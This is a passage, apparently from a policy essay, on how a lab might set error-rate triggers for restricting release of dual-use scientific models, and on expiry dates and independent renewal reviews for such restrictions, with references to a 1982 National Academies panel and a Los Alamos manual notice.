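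The lab has to restrict models before their error falls to the dangerous level, because outsiders could improve a released model. If 10% error is dangerous and outsiders could cut a released model's error by a quarter, the trigger for restriction should be about 13%, because a quarter off 13.3% is 10%. That rules out releasing version 5. If outsiders could make two such cuts, the trigger should be about 18%, which also rules out version 4. A lab that set the trigger at 10% would release version 5, and an outsider could then produce the equivalent of version 6.

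Triggers work only for dangers that somebody has thought of. They also tempt a lab to stop measuring just short of the threshold. In weapons work the threshold itself may be secret, since knowing that 10% accuracy is enough for a designer would help a rival. The lab could publish its triggers and keep the numbers internal, but outsiders could not then check whether it followed its own rule.

The lab could also give every restriction an expiry date. This addresses the reviewer's bias, because someone has to argue for keeping the tool closed rather than for releasing it. Industry leaders told the National Academies panel in 1982 that they wanted controls to end promptly once a technology was no longer advanced or the United States had lost its monopoly. Los Alamos's old notice about the MCNP manual shows how long a restriction can last without an expiry date.

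How long a restriction should last depends on how long others will need to catch up. Six months may be enough for a general training method, while weights from controlled simulations might stay restricted for several years. Releasing those weights automatically would be reckless, so their expiry date should trigger a new review instead. Renewal could become a formality if the same reviewer copies the previous reasons each time. To prevent this, a different reviewer could handle each renewal and would have to explain in writing what a rival still couldn't get elsewhere.
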